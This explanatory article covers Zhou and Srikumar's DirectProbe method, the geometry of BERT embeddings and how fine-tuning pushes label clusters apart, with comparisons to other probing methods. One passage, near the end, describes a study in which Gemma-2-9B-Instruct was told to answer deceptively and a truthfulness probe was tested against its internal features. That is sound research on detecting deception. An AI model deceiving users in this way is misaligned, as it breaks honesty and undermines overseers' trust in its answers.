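# Vivek Srikumar and Yichu Zhou on the geometry of language-model embeddings and how fine-tuning changes BERT

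## How DirectProbe examines embeddings without choosing a classifier

Vivek Srikumar and Yichu Zhou are computer scientists who study how language models arrange words and sentences as points in space. They did this work at the University of Utah's School of Computing. Zhou and Srikumar's *DirectProbe* (2021) describes a method for judging that arrangement by its geometry. A second joint paper, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021, presented at a conference in 2022), uses the method to follow a model through further training.

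### Embeddings and probes

A language model works on numbers, so it turns each word of a text into a long list of them, called the word's *embedding* or representation. An embedding of 768 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. In the models discussed here, the point's position depends on context, so "bank" has a different position in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

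The main model in both papers is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers, each of which produces a new embedding of every word. Each embedding is a list of 768 numbers in the base version and 1,024 in the large version. Zhou and Srikumar also examined RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and ELMo, an older model of a different design. When a task concerns a pair of words, they join the two words' embeddings end to end.

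People either freeze such a model and feed its embeddings to another program, or *fine-tune* it by training its weights further on a labelled task, which moves the embeddings to different points in space.

Nobody can tell a word's grammatical properties by looking at the 768 numbers in its embedding. Researchers usually train a second, small program, called a *probe classifier*, to predict a property such as part of speech from frozen embeddings. If the probe labels unseen words correctly, they infer that the embeddings carry that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this method at length. The simplest probes, such as logistic regression, are linear, meaning that they divide the space with flat boundaries, which are lines in two dimensions and planes in three. A neural network with one or two hidden layers can learn boundaries that bend. Labels are *linearly separable*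 when flat boundaries can divide their points without error.

### The case against relying on one probe

Zhou and Srikumar object to judging an embedding by a single probe. They argue that a probe's accuracy depends partly on chance factors in training, such as its random initial weights, and partly on the type of classifier, since one embedding may suit a linear model while another needs curved boundaries. In their view, one should ideally judge an embedding by the best classifier it allows, considering both accuracy and complexity, but no one can try every classifier to find it. They conclude that one should study the whole set of classifiers that fit the training data by examining how the embedded points are laid out.

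Their evidence on how chance affects training comes from the preposition role task. A classifier must name the part a preposition plays in the scene described, so that "at" marks a time in "at noon" and a place in "at home". Srikumar helped design the labelling scheme. The data has 4,282 training items and 457 test items. Zhou and Srikumar used 21 classifiers: logistic regression, four networks with one hidden layer and sixteen with two. They trained each classifier ten times on each of five embeddings, from different starting points. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs, in percentage points of test accuracy. For the networks, it shows the size with the widest gap.

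| Embedding | Logistic regression | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| BERT-large | 0.22 | 3.28 | 7.88 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.44 | 2.63 | 3.94 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.44 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| ELMo | 0.65 | 2.85 | 5.48 |

A two-layer network on BERT-large had the widest of the 105 gaps. Its accuracy ranged from 64.33% to 72.21%, a difference of 36 of the 457 test prepositions, though only the starting point changed between runs. Logistic regression's accuracy hardly changed on any embedding, because its training problem is convex and every starting point leads towards the same solution.

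The premise therefore holds for networks but not for the most common linear probe. Averaging over runs is also an easy remedy, and Zhou and Srikumar used it when they reported accuracies. On this task, logistic regression had the best average accuracy for four of the five embeddings.

Newer measurements are just as mixed. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) lists probe accuracy for seven language models over three training seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Accuracy ranged from 0.479 to 0.625 for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B but was 0.625 all three times for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses logistic regression probes, scored by how well they rank one class above the other, with 1 as a perfect score. The standard deviation of the scores across seeds stayed below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, even though the seeds there also changed which items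 were used for training and testing.

The choice of classifier therefore matters more. Across five tasks and five embeddings, a neural network had the best average accuracy in 18 of the 25 pairings and a linear model in the other seven. For BERT-base, a network won on every task, although a linear model could fit each training set perfectly. These results support the claim that different embeddings need different probes, but somewhat less strongly than the counts suggest. Twenty of the 21 candidates were networks, and Zhou and Srikumar picked the winner by test accuracy, so chance alone would favour a network. A network's advantage can also be small. On the role task with BERT-base, the winning network averaged 77.48%, while logistic regression reached 76.59% in its best run.

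### Two rival remedies

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already addressed the worry that a flexible probe might learn a task itself, with little help from the embedding. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, two probes had nearly equal accuracy but differed greatly in how much they could have memorised. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.

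The control task has its own faults. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, has only one label in the control task, so the best possible model of the task only memorises and the task looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when a random language model replaced a trained one, which should not happen if the control measures only the probe. Belinkov adds that the design suits properties of single words and is hard to extend to whole sentences.

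Researchers still use selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a check on probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a variant to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In that test, all 50 probes at the main layers outperformed control probes trained on shuffled labels.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, changed what the probe measures. They counted the bits that someone with the embeddings and their labels must send so that someone with only the embeddings can recover every label. In one version of the calculation, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on through the data. If the embeddings have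 a clear structure with respect to the labels, the probe learns it early and the total number of bits stays small. The total therefore reflects how much data the probe needed as well as how accurate it became.

On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). This measure corrected that mistake, since the real tags took 163 kilobits to transmit and the random ones 267. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's first and second layers differently depending on the random seed. The first layer led with one seed, 97.48% to 97.31%, but trailed with another, 97.38% to 97.48%. The code lengths kept the two layers well apart for all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried.

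Description length, which appeared a year before DirectProbe, is therefore a good answer to the problem of instability. But it still requires a probe, and Belinkov points out that the result depends on which classifier does the compressing. Zhou and Srikumar likewise object that the success of earlier attempts to reform probing, including comparisons with several controls, still depends on a choice of classifiers.

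### The version space

Their alternative borrows an idea that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 1982. The *version space* of a task is the set of all classifiers that fit its training data. Zhou and Srikumar allow for some error and write it as

V_ε(H, E, D) = { h ∈ H : err(h, E, D) ≤ ε }

Here H is the collection of classifiers under consideration, E is the embedding, D is the labelled training set, err is the share of training items that a classifier h gets wrong, and ε is the chosen limit on that share. The formula defines the set of classifiers within this limit and involves no training. Zhou and Srikumar's working idea is that a larger set makes learning easier, because a learner has more acceptable classifiers to find.

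Nobody can list the members of this set, and its size is also hard to determine. If H contains every possible function, the version space is infinite for any embedding that puts differently labelled items at different points, so we could not rank embeddings by counting its members. Zhou and Srikumar therefore use a measurable geometric substitute.

A classifier that fits the training data must have a boundary, where its predicted label changes, somewhere between any two points with different labels. Zhou and Srikumar approximate any such boundary, even a curved one, with flat pieces. These pieces divide the training points into groups that each have a single label. Each group has a *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains it, which in two dimensions has the shape of a rubber band stretched around nails. The boundaries pass through the gaps between hulls of different labels,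 so wide gaps leave room for many boundaries.

This is only an approximation, because a classifier with a sufficiently irregular boundary could fit every training point and still cut through a hull. The gaps cover only classifiers that assign one label throughout each hull, which are arguably the ones worth having.

### The algorithm

The task is now to sort the training points into groups. Every group must hold a single label, groups with different labels must have hulls that do not overlap, and there should be as few groups as possible. Without the last condition, each point could simply form a group of its own. DirectProbe builds these groups, or *label clusters*, from the bottom up:

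1. Treat every training point as a cluster.
2. Among pairs of clusters with the same label, take the pair whose centres (the averages of their points) are closest.
3. Check whether the hull of the combined pair would overlap a cluster of another label.
4. If it would not, merge the pair. If it would, keep the two apart and flag the pair, so that the program does not try it again.
5. Repeat until no unflagged pair remains.

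The overlap check in step 3 is a linear program, a standard type of problem that existing solvers can solve exactly. Two hulls are separate if and only if a flat boundary lies between them, so the solver searches for a list of weights w and a number b such that w·x + b is at least 1 for every point x in one cluster and at most −1 for every point in the other. If no such w and b exist, the hulls overlap.

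In a small example, four circles lie at (0,0), (1,0), (5,0) and (6,0), and two squares lie at (3,0) and (3,1). The two left-hand circles are 1 apart, as are the two right-hand circles and the two squares. Each of these pairs can merge without overlapping points of the other label. The only remaining clusters that share a label are the two circle clusters, but their combined hull is the line segment from (0,0) to (6,0), which passes through the square at (3,0).

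The linear program has no solution because the square at (3,0) lies halfway between the circles at (1,0) and (5,0). The value of w·x + b at the square must therefore be the average of its values at those circles. That average is at least 1, but the constraint for the square requires at most −1. DirectProbe does not make the merge and stops with three clusters for two labels, because no straight line can separate the circles from the squares.

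The *cluster distance* is the shortest straight-line distance between two hulls. To find it, Zhou and Srikumar train a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose flat boundary is as far as possible from both clusters. The distance from the boundary to the nearest point is the *margin*, and the cluster distance is twice the margin. In the example, the best boundary between the left-hand circles and the squares is the vertical line through 2, with a margin of 1, so the cluster distance is 2. By symmetry, the right-hand circles are also 2 from the squares. The centre of each cluster of circles is about 2.55 from the centre of the squares, but the distances between centres decide only the order of merging. Zhou and Srikumar then tested whether cluster distances predict the accuracy of classifiers and whether fine-tuning increases them.

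Fewer clusters are not always farther apart. If we delete the square at (3,0), perhaps because an annotator mislabelled it, all four circles merge into one cluster. Each label then has one cluster and the labels are linearly separable, but the gap shrinks from 2 to 1 because the remaining square is just above the long cluster of circles.

### What greedy merging can miss

DirectProbe always makes the closest available merge and never undoes one, so it may end with more clusters than necessary. Suppose the circles are at (0,0), (3,0), (0,4) and (3,−4), and the squares are at (1,2) and (2,−2). The circles at (0,0) and (3,0) are the closest pair, so they merge first, and the line between them prevents the squares from merging. The procedure ends with four clusters. It could have ended with three if (0,0) had merged with (0,4) and (3,0) with (3,−4), because the squares could then have merged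 in the space between the two pairs. Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge that the method is a heuristic and isn't guaranteed to find the minimum number of clusters.

This weakness doesn't affect the test for linear separability. If the full hulls of the labels don't overlap, every partial cluster lies inside its own label's hull, so no merge fails and the procedure ends with one cluster per label. The count therefore equals the number of labels exactly when the labels are linearly separable. It is an upper estimate only when they are not.

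Finding that the hulls do not overlap may be weak evidence in a large space. In 768 dimensions, any 769 points that do not all lie in one hyperplane can be divided into any two groups without the hulls overlapping. The preposition role task has 46 labels, with about 93 training points each on average, so many pairs of labels would be separable whatever the embedding encoded. Random labels would often be separable too, which is a version of Hewitt and Liang's worry. The width of the gaps between hulls is probably better evidence, since random labels would tend to mix the points and narrow the gaps.

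### What "without classifiers" means

DirectProbe uses linear classifiers internally, although the 2021 paper is subtitled *Studying Representations without Classifiers*. It solves many small linear separation problems. Each successful overlap check produces a flat boundary that could serve as a classifier for the two clusters concerned, and each distance comes from a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier. But DirectProbe does not choose one type of probe for the whole task and treat that probe's accuracy as the quality of the embedding. Belinkov accordingly files the method under "parameter-less" probing classifiers. In *MetaProbe*, Zhou and Srikumar (2023) describe it as supervised clustering, since it needs labelled data. For that study, they trained 1,010 classifiers for each combination of dataset and embedding, to approximate the full set by sampling.

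When the separation problems are solved exactly, the result doesn't depend on a random starting point, because two hulls either overlap or don't, and only one boundary has the widest margin. In practice, this requires Gurobi, a licensed solver that the Utah group's released code, utahnlp's *DirectProbe*, uses for the overlap checks. If Gurobi is missing, the program uses a linear support vector machine instead. According to the instructions, the results then become unstable and hard to reproduce, and may contain different clusters.

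The method is also fairly quick. Overlaps usually appear only in the last few merges, so the released version first merges to the end without checking for them, then returns to the first faulty merge and checks each step from there. On the slowest of the five tasks, clustering the training points and labelling the test points took six hours, compared with 31 hours for tuning and training all 21 classifiers. A single logistic regression would take far less time.

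DirectProbe still involves choices, including using straight-line distance, guiding merges by cluster centres, and treating clusters as convex shapes. The user must also choose how to handle stray points. A point surrounded by another label usually ends up in a cluster of one or two, and a user could delete such clusters to allow an error ε above zero. Zhou and Srikumar kept them all for simplicity, so their experiments concern classifiers that make no training errors, and one wrong annotation can be enough to split a label into two clusters.

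## How well label clusters predict classifiers and model behaviour

Zhou and Srikumar tested DirectProbe on five English tasks, using the same five embeddings as in their classifier comparison. Besides the preposition role task, they used a function task, which asks what meaning the preposition itself expresses. In "she works at a bank", "at" expresses a place, but its role is to introduce an employer. The other tasks ask for a word's part of speech, the semantic relation between two nouns (such as cause and effect) and the grammatical dependency between two words.

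### Cluster counts

In 24 of the 25 pairings of task and embedding, DirectProbe found exactly one cluster per label, so the labels were linearly separable. The exception was part-of-speech tagging with RoBERTa-large, which gave 1,487 clusters for 17 labels. A linear support vector machine fitted the training data perfectly in the same 24 cases and reached 99.97% training accuracy in the other. This agreement is a useful check on DirectProbe, but both methods measure the same property, linear separability.

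The exception shows how sensitive the count is to a few words. The training set has 16,860 words, so an accuracy of 99.97% means about five were misclassified. Deleting those five would probably have brought the count back to about 17, but Zhou and Srikumar kept them.

Zhou and Srikumar took RoBERTa-large's 1,487 clusters as a sign that its best classifier is not linear. A neural network was the most accurate classifier for RoBERTa-large, but networks were also the most accurate for the four embeddings with 17 clusters each. Zhou and Srikumar note that the best classifier for separable labels is not always linear. The number of clusters did not predict accuracy either. The best classifier reached 94.25% on RoBERTa-large, compared with 94.11% on BERT-base and 89.54% on BERT-large, which had 17 clusters each.

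### Why separability is cheap in high dimensions

A flat boundary in d dimensions consists of the points where w·x + b = 0. It has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights in w and b itself. Suppose we have d + 1 points and want w·x + b to equal 1 at every point with one label and −1 at every point with the other. Each point gives one linear equation, so there are d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have a solution for every labelling if the points are in *general position*, meaning here that no single flat surface contains them all.

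A line in a plane can separate any one of three points from the other two unless all three lie on one line. Four points can be labelled so that no line separates the labels, for example when one pair of opposite corners of a square has one label and the other pair has another.

With more than d + 1 points, some two-label assignments are not separable, but most still are until the number of points reaches 2(d + 1). Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that exactly half are separable at that number, if the points have no special alignments. In 768 dimensions, every labelling of up to 769 such points is therefore separable, and a random labelling of 1,538 has an even chance of being separable.

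DirectProbe compares clusters two at a time, so the relevant number of points is the total for each pair of labels. On the role task, that total averages about 186. A few pairs of common labels may have more than 769 points, but most of the 1,035 pairs would be separable whatever the embeddings encoded. Finding 46 clusters, one for each label, is therefore almost no evidence that BERT represents preposition roles.

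Part-of-speech tagging is a harder test because an average pair of labels has about 1,984 words. For semantic relations and dependencies, the joined BERT-base embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, so 3,074 randomly labelled points would have an even chance of being linearly separable. An average pair of labels has only about 1,600 points for semantic relations and 1,791 for dependencies. Part-of-speech tagging is therefore the only one of the five tasks where we can learn much about BERT-base from separability.

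### Distances and confusable labels

The distances between clusters are more informative than the number of clusters. Zhou and Srikumar measured the smallest distance between any two clusters with different labels in each of BERT-base's 12 layers. On all five tasks, both this distance and the accuracy of the best classifier rose from layer to layer and then fell. They add that the relationship between the two is not simply linear.

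The minimum distance between clusters is a fairly fragile measure because it depends on one pair of clusters, and perhaps on a few points at their edges. It also depends on scale, since doubling every number in a layer's embeddings would double every distance without changing how separable the labels are. It cannot rank tasks by difficulty either. In the last layer, the role task had the largest minimum distance of the five tasks (0.778) but the lowest accuracy, while part-of-speech tagging had the smallest (0.301) but the highest accuracy.

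Zhou and Srikumar also asked whether a classifier tends to confuse labels whose clusters are close together. They measured the distance between every pair of labels in BERT-base's last layer, split the distances evenly into small, medium and large, and sorted the best classifier's errors into these three groups.

| Task | Errors among the closest pairs | Number of closest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 97.17% | 555 of 1,035 (54%) |
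| Preposition function | 96.88% | 324 of 780 (42%) |
| Part of speech | 99.19% | 102 of 136 (75%) |
| Semantic relation | 93.20% | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| Dependency | 99.97% | 928 of 1,081 (86%) |

Nearly all dependency errors fell among the closest pairs, but this is the least informative result because those pairs made up 86% of all pairs. The results for prepositions and semantic relations are better evidence, because the closest pairs made up only about half of all pairs but accounted for well over 90% of the errors.

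Even given these base rates, some of the link between distance and confusion may come from label frequency alone. A common label has more points, which tends to give it a larger hull that lies closer to its neighbours. It also appears more often in the test data, so it has more chances to cause errors.

Distances between embeddings and label clusters can also help identify doubtful annotations. In a sentence that begins "our new mobile number is", annotators labelled "our" as Gestalt, a broad category, but its embedding lay near the Possessor cluster. The guidelines reserve Possessor for cases where the thing possessed has monetary value and can be transferred, which is arguably true of a phone number.

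### Labelling by the nearest cluster

Zhou and Srikumar also used the clusters to classify test points, giving each one the label of its closest cluster. This method requires no choice of model type and no tuning. They proposed its accuracy as an estimate of what the best trained classifier could achieve.

The accuracies in the table below are for BERT-base. The last two columns are calculated from Zhou and Srikumar's results for all five embeddings. They show how far the nearest-cluster method trailed the best classifier, in percentage points, and the Pearson correlation between the two accuracies.

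| Task | Best classifier | Nearest cluster | Range of gaps | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 77.48% | 76.58% | 0.70–3.52 | 0.90 |
| Preposition function | 86.30% | 86.21% | 0.09–3.69 | 0.88 |
| Part of speech | 94.11% | 93.59% | 0.15–1.85 | 0.99 |
| Semantic relation | 86.43% | 80.27% | 5.41–8.78 | 0.54 |
| Dependency | 91.52% | 87.49% | 4.03–6.12 | 0.94 |

The method always did better than copying the label of the single nearest training point, so the clusters help. It came close to the best classifier on the three tasks about single words but trailed by at least four points on the two about pairs, probably because straight-line distance weights every dimension of the joined embeddings equally, whereas a trained classifier can learn which dimensions matter.

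An estimate that is too low could still rank embeddings correctly. The correlations are high for four tasks but not for semantic relations, although Zhou and Srikumar describe them as high for every task. Each correlation is also calculated from only five embeddings. On the four tasks with high correlations, BERT-large came last by both measures, and one such low point can raise a correlation considerably.

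### MetaProbe

*MetaProbe*, the 2023 study, goes further and tries to predict how a whole population of classifiers will label a point. Zhou and Srikumar built it in these steps:

1. Run DirectProbe on a labelled training set to obtain the clusters.
2. Train 1,010 classifiers on the same data. They range from linear models to networks with two hidden layers, with ten random starting points for each design.
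3. Create 20,000 artificial points. Each lies at a random position on the straight line between two randomly chosen training points.
4. Let all the classifiers label each artificial point and record the votes. If 909 of the 1,010 choose label A, for example, A's share is 90%.
5. Describe each point's relation to its ten nearest clusters by geometric features, such as its distance from the cluster and whether the cluster could absorb it without overlapping another label.
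6. Train a linear model to predict the vote shares from these features. It gives each cluster a score, adds up the scores for each label and converts the totals into probabilities.

The artificial points are necessary because the classifiers have already learned the labels of the real training points. The artificial points have no true labels, but predicting votes doesn't require them.

The model learns one weight per feature and can apply the same weights to any task. To test this, Zhou and Srikumar paired each of five datasets with RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, and trained the model on 2,000 artificial points from each of the ten pairs. They then applied it without further training to five new datasets with ELMo and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The new datasets covered named entities, semantic relations and questions about air travel.

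MetaProbe's accuracy on the ten new combinations ranged from 74.35% to 96.45%. It beat the nearest-training-point method on nine. Against a linear probe trained specifically for each combination, it won on two, tied on one and lost on seven, by at most 3.5 percentage points. This is a strong result because MetaProbe's weights were learned on other tasks and other models. The method still needed each task's labelled training data, though, because DirectProbe uses it to build the clusters.

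These scores measure agreement with the true labels, although MetaProbe is meant to predict the classifiers' votes. Two predictors that are each right 75% of the time may agree on as few as half of the items, so the scores do not establish how well MetaProbe predicts those votes. The results therefore show that the geometric features support accurate labelling, but provide only indirect evidence that they explain how classifiers decide.

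Zhou and Srikumar also trained MetaProbe separately on each of the ten original combinations and compared the weights. They report correlations from 0.58 to 0.97, with an average of 0.80, and conclude that classifiers rely on universal geometric patterns. That conclusion is strong given that all ten combinations use RoBERTa and that the highest correlation is between the preposition role and function tasks, which label the same prepositions. MetaProbe's success on ELMo and DistilBERT is better evidence that the patterns carry over.

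The features with the largest weights measure how much the boundary between two clusters would move if the new point were added to one of them. When the boundary would move a lot, classifiers tend not to choose that cluster's label, even if the cluster is close. Removing these and related features lowered performance by 41 percentage points on the air-travel questions with DistilBERT, but by less than nine on every other combination of dataset and model.

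DirectProbe's main practical limit is speed. It becomes extremely slow above 20,000 training examples, and none of the ten datasets in the 2023 study had more than 16,860.

### What the language model itself uses

A classifier added later may make good use of a property encoded in an embedding even if the language model itself does not use it. Suppose an engineer appended one number to every embedding to encode the word's part of speech, and all later layers ignored it. DirectProbe would find well-separated clusters and MetaProbe could predict how classifiers would label the words, but deleting the number would not change any of the language model's predictions.

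Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished. The evidence in that review is mixed. In a 2018 experiment, researchers used a probe to adjust a language model's internal states, and the model became better at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects. This suggests the model did use the information the probe detected.

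Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting information from BERT's embeddings. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the embeddings, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered embeddings to the part of BERT that predicts words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

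A linear probe could identify the first word of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting this information did not reduce BERT's word accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Deleting broad part-of-speech categories, however, cut word accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, whereas deleting random directions cut it only to 89.65%. BERT thus appears to use parts of speech at this stage but not the starts of phrases, although a probe can detect both.

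The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. For grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 directions. Word accuracy fell to 7.05%, but removing random directions lowered it to 12.31%, so the test could provide little evidence about dependencies in particular.

Zhou and Srikumar also co-wrote *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (Karidi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which uses BERT's predictions to study ambiguous words. For example, "in" marks a place in "The event is in London" and a time in "The event is in October". The researchers took the embedding that BERT produces for "in" in one sentence and searched for an artificial input, a *pseudoword*, that makes BERT reproduce it. They then hid "London", replaced "in" with the pseudoword and let BERT fill the gap. If BERT suggests other cities,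 the pseudoword has kept the sense of place.

On 94 hand-written sentences, BERT's first suggestion fitted the original sense 39.8% of the time with the ordinary input and 77.6% with the pseudoword. When the researchers moved gradually from one sense's pseudoword to the other's, the suggestions also changed gradually. Some positions were "sense voids", where the suggestions fitted no sense. With a pseudoword from "The event is in Canada", BERT suggested names of countries, but when the pseudoword was moved far enough, it suggested adjectives such as "annual".

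This is more direct evidence than a probe can give that position in the space affects what BERT does. But part of the improvement may come from leakage, because BERT produced the original embedding with the hidden word in its input. Its top prediction was exactly that word in 24.5% of cases, up from 5.3%. Pseudowords also transferred poorly to new sentences. One made from "The book is for reading" still led BERT to predict "reading" when the sentence was about a cup. Karidi and colleagues had more success when they fitted one pseudoword to several sentences that shared a sense. The top prediction was then right 57.4% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the ordinary input.

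The gap between what probes find and what models do persists in newer models. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. None of the three kinds of probe significantly predicted overall performance on this test. The study could have missed a weak relation because it covered only 32 models, and it did not alter any model's embeddings.

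Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did intervene. They studied a linear probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model that they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity down into thousands of features. They then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

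Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that mattered mainly to the probe, 6% of the answers changed, compared with 1% for random features. The difference was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, at 12.2% compared with 8.5%. Features that matter mainly to the probe may therefore have some influence on the model's answers, at least for this model and task.

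## The claim that fine-tuning pushes labels apart

Zhou and Srikumar first tested the effect of fine-tuning in the 2021 paper. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each of their five tasks and examined its last layer before and after. The table shows the smallest distance between clusters with different labels and the accuracy of the best classifier. The last column shows the share of the original errors that disappeared, calculated from those accuracies.

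| Task | Minimum distance | Accuracy | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.778 → 4.231 | 77.51% → 81.62% | 4.11 | 18% |
| Preposition function | 0.333 → 2.686 | 86.13% → 88.40% | 2.27 | 16% |
| Part of speech | 0.301 → 0.770 | 93.59% → 95.95% | 2.36 | 37% |
| Semantic relation | 0.421 → 4.734 | 86.85% → 90.03% | 3.18 | 24% |
| Dependency | 0.345 → 1.075 | 91.52% → 94.82% | 3.30 | 39% |

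Accuracy and the distance between clusters rose on every task. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that fine-tuning pushes the clusters apart, which enlarges the version space and makes it easier to find a classifier that also works on new items.

However, larger growth in distance did not bring a larger gain in accuracy. For semantic relations, the minimum distance grew more than elevenfold and accuracy rose by 3.18 points, while for dependencies the distance only tripled and accuracy rose by 3.30 points. The two tasks with the least growth in distance lost the largest share of their errors. Five tasks that differ so much in difficulty are too few to rule out a link, but nobody could have predicted the size of the gains from these distances.

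### Five sizes of BERT

For the broader 2022 study, Zhou and Srikumar used five versions of BERT, from BERT-tiny, which has 2 layers and embeddings of 128 numbers, to BERT-base. They left out BERT-large because its results varied too much between fine-tuning runs. They kept four of the tasks and replaced semantic relations with question classification, which sorts questions into 50 types. For this task, they used the embedding of a special marker that BERT places at the start of each sentence.

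Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned each model on each task with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained BERT-base for three passes through the data and the smaller models for ten. The learning rate, which sets the overall step size, was 0.0003. BERT's creators had recommended 0.00002 to 0.00005, so BERT-base may have changed more here than it usually does in fine-tuning.

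Zhou and Srikumar then froze the models and trained new probes on the original and fine-tuned embeddings, averaging accuracy over five runs. All these probes were neural networks with two hidden layers. This makes the comparison consistent, but they had warned in their first paper against relying on one type of classifier.

In 16 of the 25 pairings of model and task, the original embeddings already had one cluster per label. In the other nine, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters every time. Five of those nine involved question classification:

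| Model | Clusters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 399 → 51 | 68.12% → 84.04% |
| BERT-mini | 127 → 52 | 74.12% → 88.36% |
| BERT-small | 113 → 51 | 81.32% → 89.60% |
| BERT-medium | 110 → 52 | 80.68% → 89.80% |
| BERT-base | 162 → 51 | 85.24% → 90.36% |

The labels were still not quite separable, since the 50 labels formed 51 or 52 clusters. But the arrangement had become much simpler. Accuracy rose most for BERT-tiny, which had started with the most clusters.

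The other tasks do not show the same pattern. On part-of-speech tagging with BERT-tiny, the number of clusters fell from 3,936 to 20 for 17 labels, but accuracy rose by only 0.91 points. On preposition function, the number fell from 402 to 40 and accuracy rose by 0.26 points, which is less than the variation between probe runs. On preposition role, it stayed at 46 and accuracy rose by 1.93 points. As with RoBERTa-large, a large number of clusters may be due to only a few words.

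### Measuring each label's nearest neighbour

When every label already has one cluster, the number of clusters cannot fall, so only distances can show a change. The 2021 test used only the smallest distance between clusters for each task. Zhou and Srikumar point out that this supports their claim only partially, because some clusters could move apart while the closest pair moved closer.

In 2022 they therefore measured the distance from each label to its nearest neighbour, which gives 46 distances for a task with 46 labels. In the last layer of BERT-base, fine-tuning increased every one of these distances on all four tasks with separable labels. This test is stricter because a single label moving closer to its nearest neighbour would have failed it. It still doesn't cover every pair, because two distant labels could move closer together without becoming nearest neighbours.

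The distances did not always grow steadily. On the role task, the distance for Stuff, a label for what something consists of, sometimes fell during training but ended higher.

Zhou and Srikumar also tracked the centres of three part-of-speech labels that began close together. They projected the centres' paths onto the two dimensions that captured most of the movement. In the last layer, the three centres moved away from one another in different directions.

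### Fine-tuning on one task and testing on another

If wider gaps improve accuracy, training that narrows the gaps should reduce accuracy. Zhou and Srikumar tested this with the preposition function task. They fine-tuned separate copies of BERT-base on function, role and part of speech, then trained probes for function on each copy without tuning the copy further.

The role task is similar to the function task. Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, whereas the function task distinguishes between them. The table shows how many of the 40 function labels moved farther from or closer to their nearest neighbour, and the mean change in that distance.

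| Fine-tuned on | Farther | Closer | Mean change | Accuracy on function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75% |
| Function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

The accuracies follow the same order as the distances. The labels also remained separable in all four cases, so counting clusters alone would not have revealed the drop to 83.24%.

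The test set has 457 prepositions, so the loss in accuracy after part-of-speech training amounts to about 21 prepositions and the gain after role training to only about four. The gain is hard to distinguish from chance, because the probes' accuracy on the untuned embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across runs.

The results from the three fine-tuned models support a link between distance and accuracy, but they do not show that distance is the cause, because each kind of training changed both the distances and the information in the embeddings. Training on part of speech may have removed details that distinguish one use of "at" from another. That would lower accuracy and bring the labels closer together, even if distance itself had no effect on accuracy.

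A label-by-label comparison would be more informative. After role training, 13 function labels were closer to their nearest neighbour, so if the hypothesis is right, probes should confuse those labels more often. Zhou and Srikumar report accuracy only for the task as a whole.

### What distance leaves out

The scale of the embeddings matters here too. If we multiply every embedding by five, the distances between clusters become five times as large, but a linear classifier with weights w/5 makes the same decisions as one with weights w did before. So growth in distance is evidence of a larger version space only if it is more than a change of scale.

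Zhou and Srikumar reply that fine-tuning does not simply scale the points, because the clusters move in different directions and by different amounts. This doesn't quite rule out scaling, which can have the same effect. For example, multiplying (1,0) and (0,2) by 5 gives (5,0) and (0,10), which moves the first point 4 to the right and the second 8 up.

Rescaling alone can't explain how the distances between function labels changed after role training. It would multiply every distance by the same factor, but some labels moved apart while others moved closer together. Rescaling may still account for part of the growth.

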